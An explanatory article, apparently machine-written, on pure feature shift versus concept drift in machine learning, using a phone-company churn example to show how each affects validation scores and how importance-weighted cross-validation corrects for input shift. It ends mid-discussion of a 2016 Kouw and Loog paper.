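# Pure feature shift and concept drift: why they need different validation, and how far feature shift alone has been studied

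## What are feature shift and concept drift?

Feature shift and concept drift are two ways the data a predictive model is used on can differ from the data it was built and tested on. In feature shift, the inputs change, so the model receives new kinds of cases or the old kinds in new proportions. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes, so cases with the same inputs now tend to turn out differently. Either change can make the model's original test score unreliable as evidence that it is fit for use, because that score comes from old data.

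A phone company might want to predict which customers will leave within three months. Its records from last year contain, for each customer, inputs X (age, type of contract, monthly bill, calls to the help line) and an output Y, which is 1 if the customer left and 0 if not. A learning algorithm uses these records, the source data, to fit a function f that predicts Y from a new customer's X. The target data come from the customers the company applies f to after launch. The company has their inputs immediately but must wait three months for their outputs.

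### What a validation score estimates

The company would like to know the model's risk, which is its expected loss under a stated distribution. A loss function L(y, f(x)) puts a price on each prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong one and 0 for a right one. For cases that follow a joint density p(x, y), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write the risk as

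R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

With the 0/1 loss, this is the probability of misclassifying a customer drawn at random from p. The risk depends on p as well as f, so the same model can have a different risk among next year's customers than among last year's.

Nobody knows p, so practitioners estimate the integral. In hold-out validation, they set aside some labelled records before training and average the model's loss on them. If the model is wrong on 240 of 2,000 held-out customers, the estimate is 12%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small dataset. In k-fold cross-validation, practitioners split the records into k parts, train on all but one, measure the loss on the part left out, repeat this until every part has been left out once, and average the k results. When k equals n, the number of records, each part is a single record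 and the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

Averaged over all possible training sets of n records, the leave-one-out score equals the risk of a model trained on n − 1 records. For any sizeable n, this is nearly the risk of a model trained on all n, which explains much of the trust people put in such scores. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) gives this result and its condition that training inputs and future inputs must follow the same distribution. The left-out record can stand in for a future customer only if both come from the same source. Hold-out validation requires the same condition.

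Written out, with s for source and t for target, the assumption is

Pₛ(X, Y) = Pₜ(X, Y)

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls this a standard assumption in machine learning. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the first book on the subject, say that textbook techniques take it for granted, but that probably any analysis of real-world data will violate it to some extent.

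### Two factors, two kinds of change

One can split any joint distribution of inputs and outputs into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which customers the company has, and P(Y|X) describes how likely a customer with given inputs is to leave. If the joint distribution has changed, at least one of these factors has changed.

Feature shift is any change in the first factor, Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X), whether or not the second also changes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives an example similar to the phone company's, in which a business predicts its customers' behaviour from socio-economic facts about them, and the mix of customers changes over the years.

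Pure feature shift is the narrower case in which P(X) changes but Pₛ(Y|X) = Pₜ(Y|X). In the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey imagines a model that uses a person's recent smoking habits to predict whether they will develop lung cancer within five years. A ban on smoking in public changes how much people smoke but not the risk that goes with a given habit (leaving aside passive smoking and possible confounders, as Storkey does).

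Concept drift is any change in the second factor, Pₛ(Y|X) ≠ Pₜ(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. In another example from Webb and colleagues, a government rewrites its tax law, and a taxpayer whose affairs have not changed since last year may no longer count as compliant.

A manager at the phone company who watches only the overall rate at which customers leave could easily confuse feature shift with concept drift, as some invented figures show. Suppose that half the customers have monthly contracts and half have annual ones, and that 30% of the monthly customers and 5% of the annual ones leave within three months. Overall, 17.5% leave. If an advertising campaign then raises the share of monthly contracts to 80% and the rate within each group stays the same, the overall rate rises to 25%. This is pure feature shift, even though the distribution of the output, P(Y), has changed. Now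 suppose instead that the mix of contracts stays the same, but a rival starts targeting monthly customers and 45% of them leave. The overall rate also rises to 25%, but this is concept drift.

For a continuous input x, both kinds of shift can be described using the density of x and a curve giving the probability of the positive class at each x. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the training values cluster around −2 and 2, and the probability rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 as x passes zero. Under pure feature shift, the clusters move to −1 and 1 and the curve stays the same. Under concept drift, the clusters stay in place, but the probability becomes high in a band around zero and low on both sides.

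Whether a feature shift is pure also depends on which inputs the model receives. Suppose the phone company had never recorded the type of contract, and nothing else in its records revealed it. After the advertising campaign, a customer with given recorded inputs would be more likely to leave than before, because that customer would be more likely to have a monthly contract. The same campaign would then cause pure feature shift for a model that receives the contract type and concept drift for a model that doesn't. Tasche proves a general result for target data that contain no kinds of input absent from the source. Dropping or coarsening inputs is guaranteed to leave P(Y|X) unchanged only if the reduced inputs carry all the information about the label that the full set carried in the source data. A claim that the relation has not changed therefore always applies to a particular list of inputs,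 and real lists are rarely complete.

### Label shift

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y), the base rate of each class, while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. It usually changes P(Y|X) as well, because P(Y|X) depends on P(Y) through Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y) / P(X).

The effect can be large. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 1% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has it with probability 0.083. If an epidemic raises the share to 10%, the probability rises to 0.5, even though the symptom is as common as before within each group. The symptom also becomes more common overall, rising from 10.8% to 18% of patients, so P(X) changes too. By the definitions above, label shift is therefore usually both feature shift and concept drift. The exception is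 when the inputs determine the label with certainty, as with a clear photograph of a cat, which shows a cat however rare cats become.

That exception may explain why *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) lists label shift among the changes that leave P(Y|X) unchanged, a classification that otherwise looks like a mistake. The paper covers models that learn one set of classes after another. The classification holds in that setting because a given input mostly keeps one fixed label. It fails in diagnosis or churn prediction, where identical inputs can have different outcomes.

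The base rate can also change without a label shift. Webb and colleagues describe a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a defect rate of 10%, and then halves the rate for one of them. The overall defect rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, and the improved product's share of the defective goods falls from a half to a third. Because P(X|Y) has changed and P(X) has not, this is concept drift without label shift or feature shift.

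### How the names came to conflict

Researchers in several fields named these changes independently. Widmer and Kubat's 1993 paper *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* distinguished "real" from "virtual" concept drift. It defined real drift as a change in the world, such as in what people count as modern music. Virtual drift happened only in the computer's model of the world, when the inputs left out something relevant or the training examples arrived in a lopsided order. This distinction does not match the two factors. An omitted input, such as the missing contract type, can make P(Y|X) change for the inputs that remain. The 1993 definition makes that virtual drift, but most later authors would call it real.

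Later papers defined the terms using probabilities, but not all in the same way. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines real drift as a change in P(Y|X). It lists conflicting interpretations of virtual drift, including one in which the boundary between the classes moves and one in which the target concept stays the same. The survey itself first describes virtual drift as a change in P(X) that does not affect P(Y|X), and a few lines later simply as a change in P(X). *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) uses the broader definition and adds the synonyms covariate drift, sampling shift, temporary drift and feature change. Readers therefore need to check whether a paper uses "virtual drift" to mean pure feature shift.

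"Covariate shift" comes from statistics, where a covariate is an input. Sugiyama and colleagues credit the term to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. It normally means pure feature shift, and it is the term to search for in work on importance weights, which correct a validation score for a change in the inputs. However, when Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions, they found one by Cieslak and Chawla in which covariate shift occurs when P(Y|X) changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution, with covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift as its main types. Their proposal is much cited, but *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) reports that new terms and types of drift have kept appearing since.

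Moreno-Torres and colleagues also limited covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the label, a condition that many later users have dropped. Their example is credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis the disease causes the symptoms, so there they allow prior probability shift instead. The reasoning is sound, because if X causes Y, something can disturb X and leave the mechanism that produces Y intact. If Y causes X, a disturbance to Y will generally alter P(Y|X), as in the epidemic. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) develops the point that the direction of prediction matters for covariate shift and concept drift, and the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls covariate shift the natural assumption when one believes that x causes y.

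Webb and colleagues object that in many real tasks some inputs influence the class, others result from it, and others share a cause with it, while many learning systems use only the correlations. In the phone company example, a monthly contract makes leaving easier, while a call to the help line about cancellation fees results from wanting to leave. The objection is right that the condition doesn't belong in the definition, since one can ask whether P(Y|X) has changed without knowing any causes. Knowing the causes still helps in judging when a pure feature shift is likely.

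The word "pure" also comes from Webb and colleagues. They call any change in P(X) covariate drift and any change in P(Y|X) class drift, and reserve "pure covariate drift" and "pure class drift" for cases in which the other factor stays fixed. A case in which both factors change can therefore be described as having both kinds of drift. The taxonomy of Moreno-Torres and colleagues is clumsier because, in problems where the inputs cause the label, its definition of concept shift requires P(X) to stay the same. A change in both factors then falls into an unnamed residual group.

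In the literature, "concept drift" often means any change in the joint distribution, including pure feature shift. Webb and colleagues use the term this way, as does the formal definition in Gama and colleagues. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) adopts this broad sense because a growing number of publications do, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes this usage as common in research on data streams, where examples arrive one after another. A paper that promises a method for concept drift may therefore deal with changes in P(X), changes in P(Y|X), or both. The software library *Frouros* (2022), however, reserves the term for changes in P(Y|X) and calls a change in P(X) "data drift".

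The term "feature shift" is also ambiguous. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that work on tables, uses it for a change in the set of columns, such as when a sensor fails and its column disappears, or engineers install a new sensor and a column appears. If the columns stay the same but their values follow a new distribution, the paper calls this "distribution shift". Its experiments only remove columns, and fill them with the training mean or, for categories, the most common value. The paper's remark that feature shift has had limited attention refers to missing and added columns, so it is not evidence in the dispute over whether researchers have neglected pure feature shift.

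In what follows the terms have these meanings, whatever words a cited author prefers:

| Term | Distribution of inputs | Relation of output to inputs | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature shift | changes | may or may not change | covariate drift, data drift, sometimes virtual drift |
| Pure feature shift | changes | stays the same | covariate shift, pure covariate drift, often virtual drift |
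| Concept drift | may or may not change | changes | real drift, class drift, concept shift, conditional change |

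## How does each kind of change make a validation score wrong?

A validation score is an average of losses. It can go wrong because the losses themselves have changed, or because the kinds of cases now occur in different proportions. To match these possibilities to the two kinds of shift, one can compute the risk in two steps, averaging over outputs first and then over inputs. The inner step gives the conditional loss,

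r(x) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(y|x) dy

which is the model's average loss on cases with inputs x. With the 0/1 loss, it is the error rate among those cases. The outer step gives the risk:

R(f) = ∫ r(x) p(x) dx

Once the company has fixed f, r(x) depends only on P(Y|X). P(X) supplies the weights in the average. A pure feature shift therefore changes the weights and leaves r(x) alone, and the risk moves by

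Rₜ − Rₛ = ∫ r(x) [pₜ(x) − pₛ(x)] dx

Concept drift changes r(x) itself. If the inputs keep their old distribution p(x), the risk moves by

Rₜ − Rₛ = ∫ [rₜ(x) − rₛ(x)] p(x) dx

When both factors change, the gap mixes the two effects, and splitting it into its causes is a separate problem.

Under either kind of change, the hold-out score estimates Rₛ, the risk under the source distribution, but the company needs Rₜ, the risk under the target distribution. Collecting more old records makes the estimate of Rₛ more precise but doesn't reduce the gap between Rₛ and Rₜ.

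### A worked example

Suppose 80% of the phone company's customers have annual contracts and 20% have monthly ones. As before, 5% of the annual customers and 30% of the monthly ones leave within three months. The company uses a model that predicts that everybody stays. It is right about 95% of annual customers and 70% of monthly ones, so its validation accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

If an advertising campaign reverses the mix, so that 20% of customers have annual contracts and 80% have monthly ones, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, even though people within each group leave at the same rate as before.

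In the concept drift case, the mix of customers stays the same, but a random fifth of the annual customers do the opposite of what they would have done. The model is now correct on 80% of the annual customers it used to get right and 20% of those it used to get wrong, so its accuracy on this group falls from 95% to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%. Overall accuracy falls to about 75.6%.

| | Annual share | Accuracy, annual | Accuracy, monthly | Overall accuracy |
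|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 80% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Pure feature shift | 20% | 95% | 70% | 75% |
| Concept drift | 80% | 77% | 70% | 75.6% |

The totals are almost the same, but the company would notice the feature shift sooner, because it can see the new mix of contracts as soon as customers sign up. Under the concept drift, the contracts, ages and bills all look as they did last year, so the company sees no sign of the change until the outcomes arrive three months later.

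Feature shift can also raise performance. Had the company validated its model on the mix with 80% monthly customers and then won over annual ones, accuracy would have risen from 75% to 90%. There is an exact condition for this. Let w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x), the importance weight, say how much more common an input has become, and suppose that the target data contain no kind of input absent from the source. Since w averages 1 over the source data, the gap under pure feature shift is

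Rₜ − Rₛ = Covₛ(r(X), w(X))

The score is too optimistic if the cases that have become more common are harder than average for the model, and too pessimistic if they are easier. If the model errs equally often on every kind of case, the covariance is zero and the score stays accurate however much the input distribution changes.

A validation score can also stay the same when the data has changed. If the mix reversed and the share of monthly customers who leave fell from 30% to 11.25%, accuracy would still be 90%.

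### Why "the boundary has not moved" does not mean "no harm"

For a classifier, the true decision boundary is where the most likely class changes from one to another. A pure feature shift cannot move this boundary. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*, argue that the shift can still affect a classifier, because the boundary it has learned may differ from the true one. They also say that research on data streams has paid pure feature shift much less attention because the true boundary does not move.

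The phone company's case is stronger evidence against the argument, because there the model has the true boundary. Both kinds of customer are more likely to stay than leave, so no classifier that uses only the type of contract can beat predicting that everybody stays. This remains true after the campaign, but accuracy still drops by 15 points. It also remains true after the concept drift, when 23% of annual customers leave but most still stay. So an unmoved boundary does not show that P(Y|X) is unchanged. Retraining on the type of contract would not improve accuracy in either case, and the company would still be wrong to promise 90% accuracy.

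With squared loss, one can split the conditional loss into two parts:

r(x) = Var(Y | X = x) + [f(x) − E(Y | X = x)]²

The variance is noise in the outcome, which no model using these inputs can remove. The squared term is the model's error at x. A pure feature shift increases the model's average error if it moves cases towards inputs where the sum of the two is larger. For monthly customers, the sum is larger because of noise, since their behaviour is harder to predict from contract type alone.

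The model's own error can be large in some region because the model is misspecified, meaning it is too simple to follow the true relation everywhere. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that such a model may fit well only in some regions of the input space. Ordinary training favours the regions with the most source data, because errors there add the most to the training loss.

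Besides misstating a model's error, a biased validation score can lead to the choice of a much worse model, as a simulation by Sugiyama and colleagues shows. They fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points from a curve that drops steeply across most of the training inputs, which centred on 1, and levels off around the test inputs, which centred on 2. They used ordinary ten-fold cross-validation to choose among eleven ways of fitting the line, which differed in how strongly they favoured training points resembling the test inputs. Over 1,000 repetitions, the chosen lines had an average test error of 0.356. The best available choice would have given 0.069, close to the 0.0625 that the noise alone contributes. Choosing by cross-validation corrected with importance weights gave 0.077.

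A flexible model can avoid misspecification and still do badly where it had few training examples. If the source data contain no cases from some region of the feature space, the held-out records contain none either, so the validation score doesn't include the model's loss there. Two models can have the same score even if one is right about every new case in that region and the other is wrong about all of them.

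### Shimodaira's result, and what it leaves open

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that misspecification affects how best to weight the source data when fitting a parametric model, which has a fixed set of adjustable numbers. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the numbers that make the source data most probable, counting every record equally. In large samples, this is the best way to fit a correctly specified model even if the inputs will shift. For a misspecified model, the best large-sample weights are the ratio of target to source density at each record's inputs. With samples of moderate size, the best choice lies somewhere between equal weights and the full ratio.

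*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives an argument for the correctly specified case. Let the loss be the log loss, −log p_θ(y|x), and let θ* be the true parameter. At any x, the expected loss of another parameter θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted distributions, which is never negative. Because θ* is at least as good as any other parameter at every x, it is also at least as good on average, whatever the input distribution P(X). A misspecified model has no parameter that is at least as good as all the others at every x. For example, a line that fits one stretch of a curve misses another, so the line with the lowest average loss depends on P(X).

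Later work strengthened the result for correctly specified models. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, maximum likelihood on source data alone matches the best error rate that any algorithm can guarantee. The excess loss shrinks roughly as

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of source records, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much an observation from the source or the target reveals about the parameters. For a line through the origin with one input, the trace is the ratio of the average squared input in the target to that in the source. If the inputs become three times as large, the excess loss is nine times as large for the same n. Fitting without weights is then still the best policy, but the company needs more data for the same precision.

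The theory for very flexible models that are misspecified is more recent. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that most earlier work on flexible models assumed correct specification, and so found weights unnecessary. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) cites a 2023 result that very flexible models also need weights when they are misspecified. This matters in practice because, as Sugiyama and colleagues remark, the models people use are usually misspecified to some degree.

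All of these results concern fitting, and none of them guarantees an accurate validation score. The true parameter minimises the risk under both input distributions, but the two minimum values can differ. Suppose the phone company replaces its crude model with a perfect one, which gives every annual customer a 5% probability of leaving and every monthly customer 30%. Its expected log loss is 0.199 on annual customers and 0.611 on monthly ones, which averages to 0.28 on the original mix and 0.53 on the mix after the campaign. No weighting or retraining could improve this model, but its validation score still understates its loss after the campaign by almost half. A team can therefore be right to fit its model without weights but still need to correct its validation score.

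### Experiments that changed only the inputs

The formulas don't show how large these losses are for real learning algorithms. Several groups studied this in experiments in the early 2020s, mostly with artificial data, where the experimenter can change P(X) while holding P(Y|X) fixed.

Oliveira and colleagues studied data streams, in which a classifier predicts each example's label and then learns from the true one. They used seven synthetic streams and three real ones, but only two of the synthetic streams, Virtual 5 and Virtual 9, contained pure feature shift. Each had 10,000 examples with two inputs and three classes. Every 2,000 or 1,000 examples, members of a class began to appear in a region that had been empty. This is an extreme form of feature shift because the new inputs were unlike any the classifier had learned from, whereas reversing the mix of contracts brings in no new kind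 of customer.

Accuracy fell under both feature shift and concept drift, but for different reasons. Dynse, which chooses a classifier from a pool for each new case, had misplaced part of a class boundary in a region with no data. After a feature shift, it had to unlearn that part even though the true relation between features and class had not changed. IGMM-CD represents each class by a set of bell-shaped clusters. After a feature shift, its old clusters were still valid, apart from a few formed from noise, and it only needed to add new ones. After concept drift, some of its old clusters were wrong, and those that remained kept causing errors.

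The authors judged that pure feature shift probably reduces accuracy about as much as mild concept drift, and less than severe concept drift. That is plausible, but their streams also differed in the size of the change. By their measure, each feature shift affected between 23% and 35% of the input space, while in two of the concept-drift streams nearly 90% of the space changed class. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how feature shift and concept drift of equal size would differ.

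Oliveira and colleagues also expected that relearning from scratch would waste useful knowledge after a pure feature shift. They built a system that adds clusters for new regions and relearns everything only when its error rate rises sharply. Removing the mechanism that adds and adjusts clusters reduced accuracy significantly on four of the seven synthetic streams, with the largest effects under feature shift, as they had predicted. But removing the full reset reduced accuracy on all seven, and the loss was greatest on Virtual 9, where the old knowledge was still correct. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that relearning a simple problem can be faster than adjusting an old model. The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble, which has no separate strategy for feature shift, scored 85.0% and 87.0% on the two feature-shift streams, against 82.7% and 85.8% for the new system. The experiments are good evidence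 that pure feature shift does harm, but weaker evidence that a stream learner must treat it differently from concept drift, at least when labels arrive immediately.

Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, looked at where in the input space errors occur. They trained five standard classifiers on 20,000 points from a bell-shaped distribution, then tested them on 20,000 new points from the same distribution and 20,000 from a version they had moved, stretched or rotated. A fixed formula determined each point's class from its inputs. They did this for twelve problems with two inputs and six with four.

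The losses ranged from almost nothing to most of the classifier's skill. In the hardest problem with two inputs, random forests (which combine many decision trees) lost 2% of their accuracy, while the other four classifiers lost between 26% and 36%. But with four inputs, the accuracy of random forests fell from 92% to 65% in the hardest case. Only three of the thirty combinations of classifier and four-input problem lost more than 25% of their accuracy, so the abstract's description of degradation above 25% "in most cases" with more inputs could mislead readers who assume it refers to accuracy. The larger figures come mainly from the Matthews correlation coefficient, a stricter measure on which zero means no better than chance.

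Bayram and Ahmed then split the input space into a dense region, where the training data were at least as dense as the shifted data, and a sparse region, where they were less dense. In the hardest two-input problem, a support vector machine classified 98.7% of cases correctly in the dense region and 70.9% in the sparse one. In the hardest four-input problem, random forests classified 91.9% and 60.4% correctly. The same pattern held for most classifiers and problems, with a few small reversals. Under the covariance formula, a validation score is too optimistic when loss tends to be higher where inputs have become more common, as it was here.

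Noise in the outcome probably did not affect these results. The paper gives formulas for the probability of each class, but several classifiers were more accurate than any classifier could be if the labels had been drawn at random with those probabilities. Each point seems to have received its more likely class instead. If so, the losses come entirely from the models' errors, and noisier regions would need a separate study.

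On the harder four-input problems, logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, was right about half the time both before and after the shift. Its score was accurate even though the model was useless, so stability under a shift doesn't show that a model is good. Whether a feature shift helps or harms can also depend on the measure. On another problem, a naive Bayes classifier's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.72 to 0.79 while its accuracy fell by 8%. The paper's table lists the F1 rise as a degradation of 9.64% because it reports changes without their sign.

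González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, studied quantification, a task in which the best method depends on the kind of shift. Quantification means estimating what share of a batch belongs to each class, such as the share of reviews that are positive, without needing the right answer for each review. They trained six methods on samples of 5,000 Amazon reviews of books and electronics and tested them on batches of 500. All six methods used logistic regression as the underlying classifier.

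Probabilistic Classify and Count (PCC) averages the classifier's predicted probabilities over the batch. If those probabilities are right and P(Y|X) has not changed, the average is right for any mix of inputs. SLD repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to fit a new base rate. This suits label shift, but when the kind of product changes, SLD can adjust the probabilities as if opinion had changed.

The results matched this reasoning. When the share of positive reviews moved by 50 percentage points under label shift, SLD's estimate was off by 2 to 3 points on average and PCC's by 16. The feature shift experiment changed the mix of books and electronics but kept half the reviews positive in each category. When the training data was all electronics and the test data all books, PCC was off by 6.5 points and SLD by 20. With the categories swapped, PCC was off by 5.5 points and SLD by 11.5. Most earlier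 evaluations of quantification had simulated only label shift, so a team relying on them would have picked SLD, the less accurate method under this feature shift.

González and colleagues conclude that PCC is preferable only if the base rate stays about the same, which their definition of "pure" covariate shift requires. Their evidence for this limit is open to question because the tests combine feature shift with concept drift. In what they call mixed covariate shift, where SLD again did better, they also changed the share of positive reviews within each category, and by Bayes' rule that generally alters P(Y|X). A pure feature shift that changes the base rate only through the mix of inputs, as the phone company's campaign does, would not by itself invalidate PCC.

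They also ran the opposite experiment, in which the distribution of reviews stayed the same and only the number of stars that counted as positive changed. The errors of all six methods grew as the training and test definitions moved apart. But in a further test, PCC's error shrank. PCC had been underestimating the share of positive reviews, which had risen from 50% to 75%. A stricter definition of "positive" at test time made the classifier count too many reviews as positive, which partly cancelled the underestimate. They call the improvement accidental and warn against crediting the method for it.

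## How should a model be validated when only its inputs will change?

After a pure feature shift, the phone company's validation score is wrong only because it weights the losses by last year's proportions. If the company knows the new proportions, it can reweight the same losses without waiting three months for new outcomes.

### The reweighting identity

The target risk is an average over the target distribution. A few steps turn it into an average over the source distribution, where the company has labels:

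Rₜ(f) = ∫∫ L(y, f(x)) pₜ(y|x) pₜ(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ L(y, f(x)) pₛ(y|x) pₜ(x) dy dx  (if P(Y|X) has not changed)

= ∫∫ L(y, f(x)) pₛ(y|x) [pₜ(x)/pₛ(x)] pₛ(x) dy dx  (if there is overlap)

= Eₛ[w(X) L(Y, f(X))]

The target risk therefore equals the source risk with each loss multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x). Overlap means that pₛ(x) is positive wherever pₜ(x) is. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) points out that without overlap, some target inputs would need a weight with zero in the denominator.

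In the phone company's case, the campaign cut the share of annual contracts from 80% to 20%, so an annual customer has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A monthly customer has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The model was right about 95% of annual customers and 70% of monthly ones, which gives a weighted accuracy of

0.8 × 0.25 × 95% + 0.2 × 4 × 70% = 19% + 56% = 75%

The company can use last year's outcomes and the new mix of contracts to calculate how accurate the model will be after the campaign.

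Weighting does not protect against concept drift. In the earlier example of concept drift, the mix of contracts stayed the same, so every weight is 1 and the weighted score is as wrong as the unweighted one. Weighting also does not help with a data pipeline fault that looks like a feature shift.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama and colleagues turned the identity into a validation procedure, which works as follows:

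1. Collect inputs from the target, such as the contracts, ages and bills of customers who joined after the campaign. They need no labels.
2. Estimate w(x) for every labelled source record.
3. Run ordinary k-fold cross-validation on the source records and note the loss on each left-out record.
4. Multiply each of these losses by the record's weight.
5. Average the weighted losses.

With parts of equal size, the score is

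R̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f₋ᵢ(xᵢ))

where f₋ᵢ is the model trained without the part that contains record i. Sugiyama and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out version, averaged over all possible training sets, equals the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 source records. The proof places no condition on the loss, the model or the training method, but it assumes that the weights are finite and that one knows them exactly.

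In practice one has to estimate them. The obvious way is to estimate the two input densities and divide one by the other, but densities are hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Bickel and colleagues show how to avoid this with a classifier that predicts whether a record comes from the source or the target. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = [P(source)/P(target)] × [P(target|x)/P(source|x)]

where P(source) and P(target) are the shares of the two groups in the pooled data. Suppose the phone company pools 1,000 old customers with 500 new ones. The pool contains 200 old and 400 new monthly customers, so the odds that a monthly customer is new are 2 to 1. Multiplying by 1,000/500 gives the correct weight of 4. For annual customers, with 800 old and 100 new, the odds are 1 to 8 and the weight is 0.25.

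The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1. If the two groups are the same size, a probability of 0.98 that a record comes from the target gives a weight of 49, and a probability of 0.99 gives 99. Kimura and Hino also describe ways to estimate the ratio without a classifier. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make averages over the source inputs match averages over the target inputs. Other methods fit the ratio directly by minimising a measure of its error.

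A team that fits a flexible model without weights still needs weights to validate it. The team has to choose how flexible the model should be, usually by cross-validation, and *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* points out that the unweighted cross-validation score is biased when the inputs shift.

Sugiyama and colleagues tested the procedure on an artificial classification problem with two inputs and 500 training points. They used it to choose how strongly to weight the training data. Ordinary cross-validation led to an average test error of 13.2%, and the weighted version led to 10.8%. The best available choices would have given 9.0%. The results were almost the same when they estimated the densities from data.

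They also tried it on brain–computer interfaces, which use electrical signals from the scalp to tell which of two movements a person intends. These signals drift between recording sessions. Across 14 datasets from five people, weighted cross-validation led to a lower error than ordinary cross-validation in three cases and never to a higher one. But the three gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on test sets of 112 trials, or one or two trials at most, so the artificial problem is much better evidence for the method.

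### What weighting costs

The weighted score of 75% is right on average, but it is less precise than the unweighted score. Most of the weight falls on the monthly customers, who are only a fifth of the validation data. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If losses are independent and have the same variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²/n_eff, the same as a plain average of n_eff losses. If 800 of 1,000 validation cases have a weight of 0.25 and the other 200 have a weight of 4, n_eff is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308.

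So the company's 1,000 old outcomes estimate accuracy about as precisely as 308 outcomes from the new mix of customers would. The standard error of the estimate is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 new outcomes. The formula is approximate because it leaves out the losses. A direct calculation gives a standard error of 2.6 points.

The effective sample size falls quickly as more inputs shift. If three independent inputs each went through the same reversal as the contracts, the fractions would multiply, and 1,000 cases would give an effective sample of about 29.

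Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, give the variance of the weighted score for a fixed model:

Var(R̂) = (1/n) (Eₜ[w(X) L²] − Rₜ²)

Without the factor w(X), this would be the variance of an ordinary score from n labelled target cases. The weighted score is therefore least reliable when the model's losses are large on inputs that are common in the target but rare in the source, which are usually the inputs a company worries about most.

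Making the weights less extreme can reduce the variance. Kimura and Hino describe two ways to do this when fitting a model. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, and the other replaces the source density in the denominator with a mixture of the source and target densities. Both introduce bias, which is a bigger problem in a validation score than in fitting. Taking square roots of the phone company's weights changes them to 0.5 and 2 and raises the effective sample size from 308 to 640. But after dividing by the sum of the weights, the estimated accuracy is 82.5%, which is the accuracy for an even mix of annual and monthly customers, a mix the company has never had and does not expect.

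### How weights can mislead model selection

A risk estimate that is right on average can still be too low most of the time. If a few rare records carry large weights, most small samples contain too few of them, so the estimate is too low. Occasionally a sample contains several, and the estimate is far too high.

Kouw and Loog demonstrated this with a single input that followed a bell curve in both datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.75 in the source and 1 in the target. They drew 10,000 validation sets of each size. With two records per set, about two-thirds of the sets gave a risk below the average. The paper's abstract has the direction reversed, but its histograms show underestimates. They also used the weighted score to choose a regularisation setting, which controls the size of a model's coefficients. The chosen setting averaged about 1 too high in the majority of two-record sets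 and about 2 too low in the rest.

With 32 records the difference had almost disappeared, so skewness looks like a minor problem when a single input shifts mildly. Kouw and Loog expect more data to be needed when there are more inputs. The effective sample size is probably a better guide than the number of records, because 1,000 records with an effective sample size of 29 may behave much like a small sample.

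An earlier paper, *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Kouw and Loog, 2016), seemed to find a more serious fault. Kouw and Loog trained a linear classifier on 100 source records and tested it on target data whose inputs were more widely spread. The variance within each class was 1 in the source and 2, 3 or 4 in the target. For those three target variances, the regularisation settings that worked best on the target data averaged 102, 207 and 296, but validation with the exact weights led to 46, 72 and 77. Kouw and Loog concluded that weighting was not enough.

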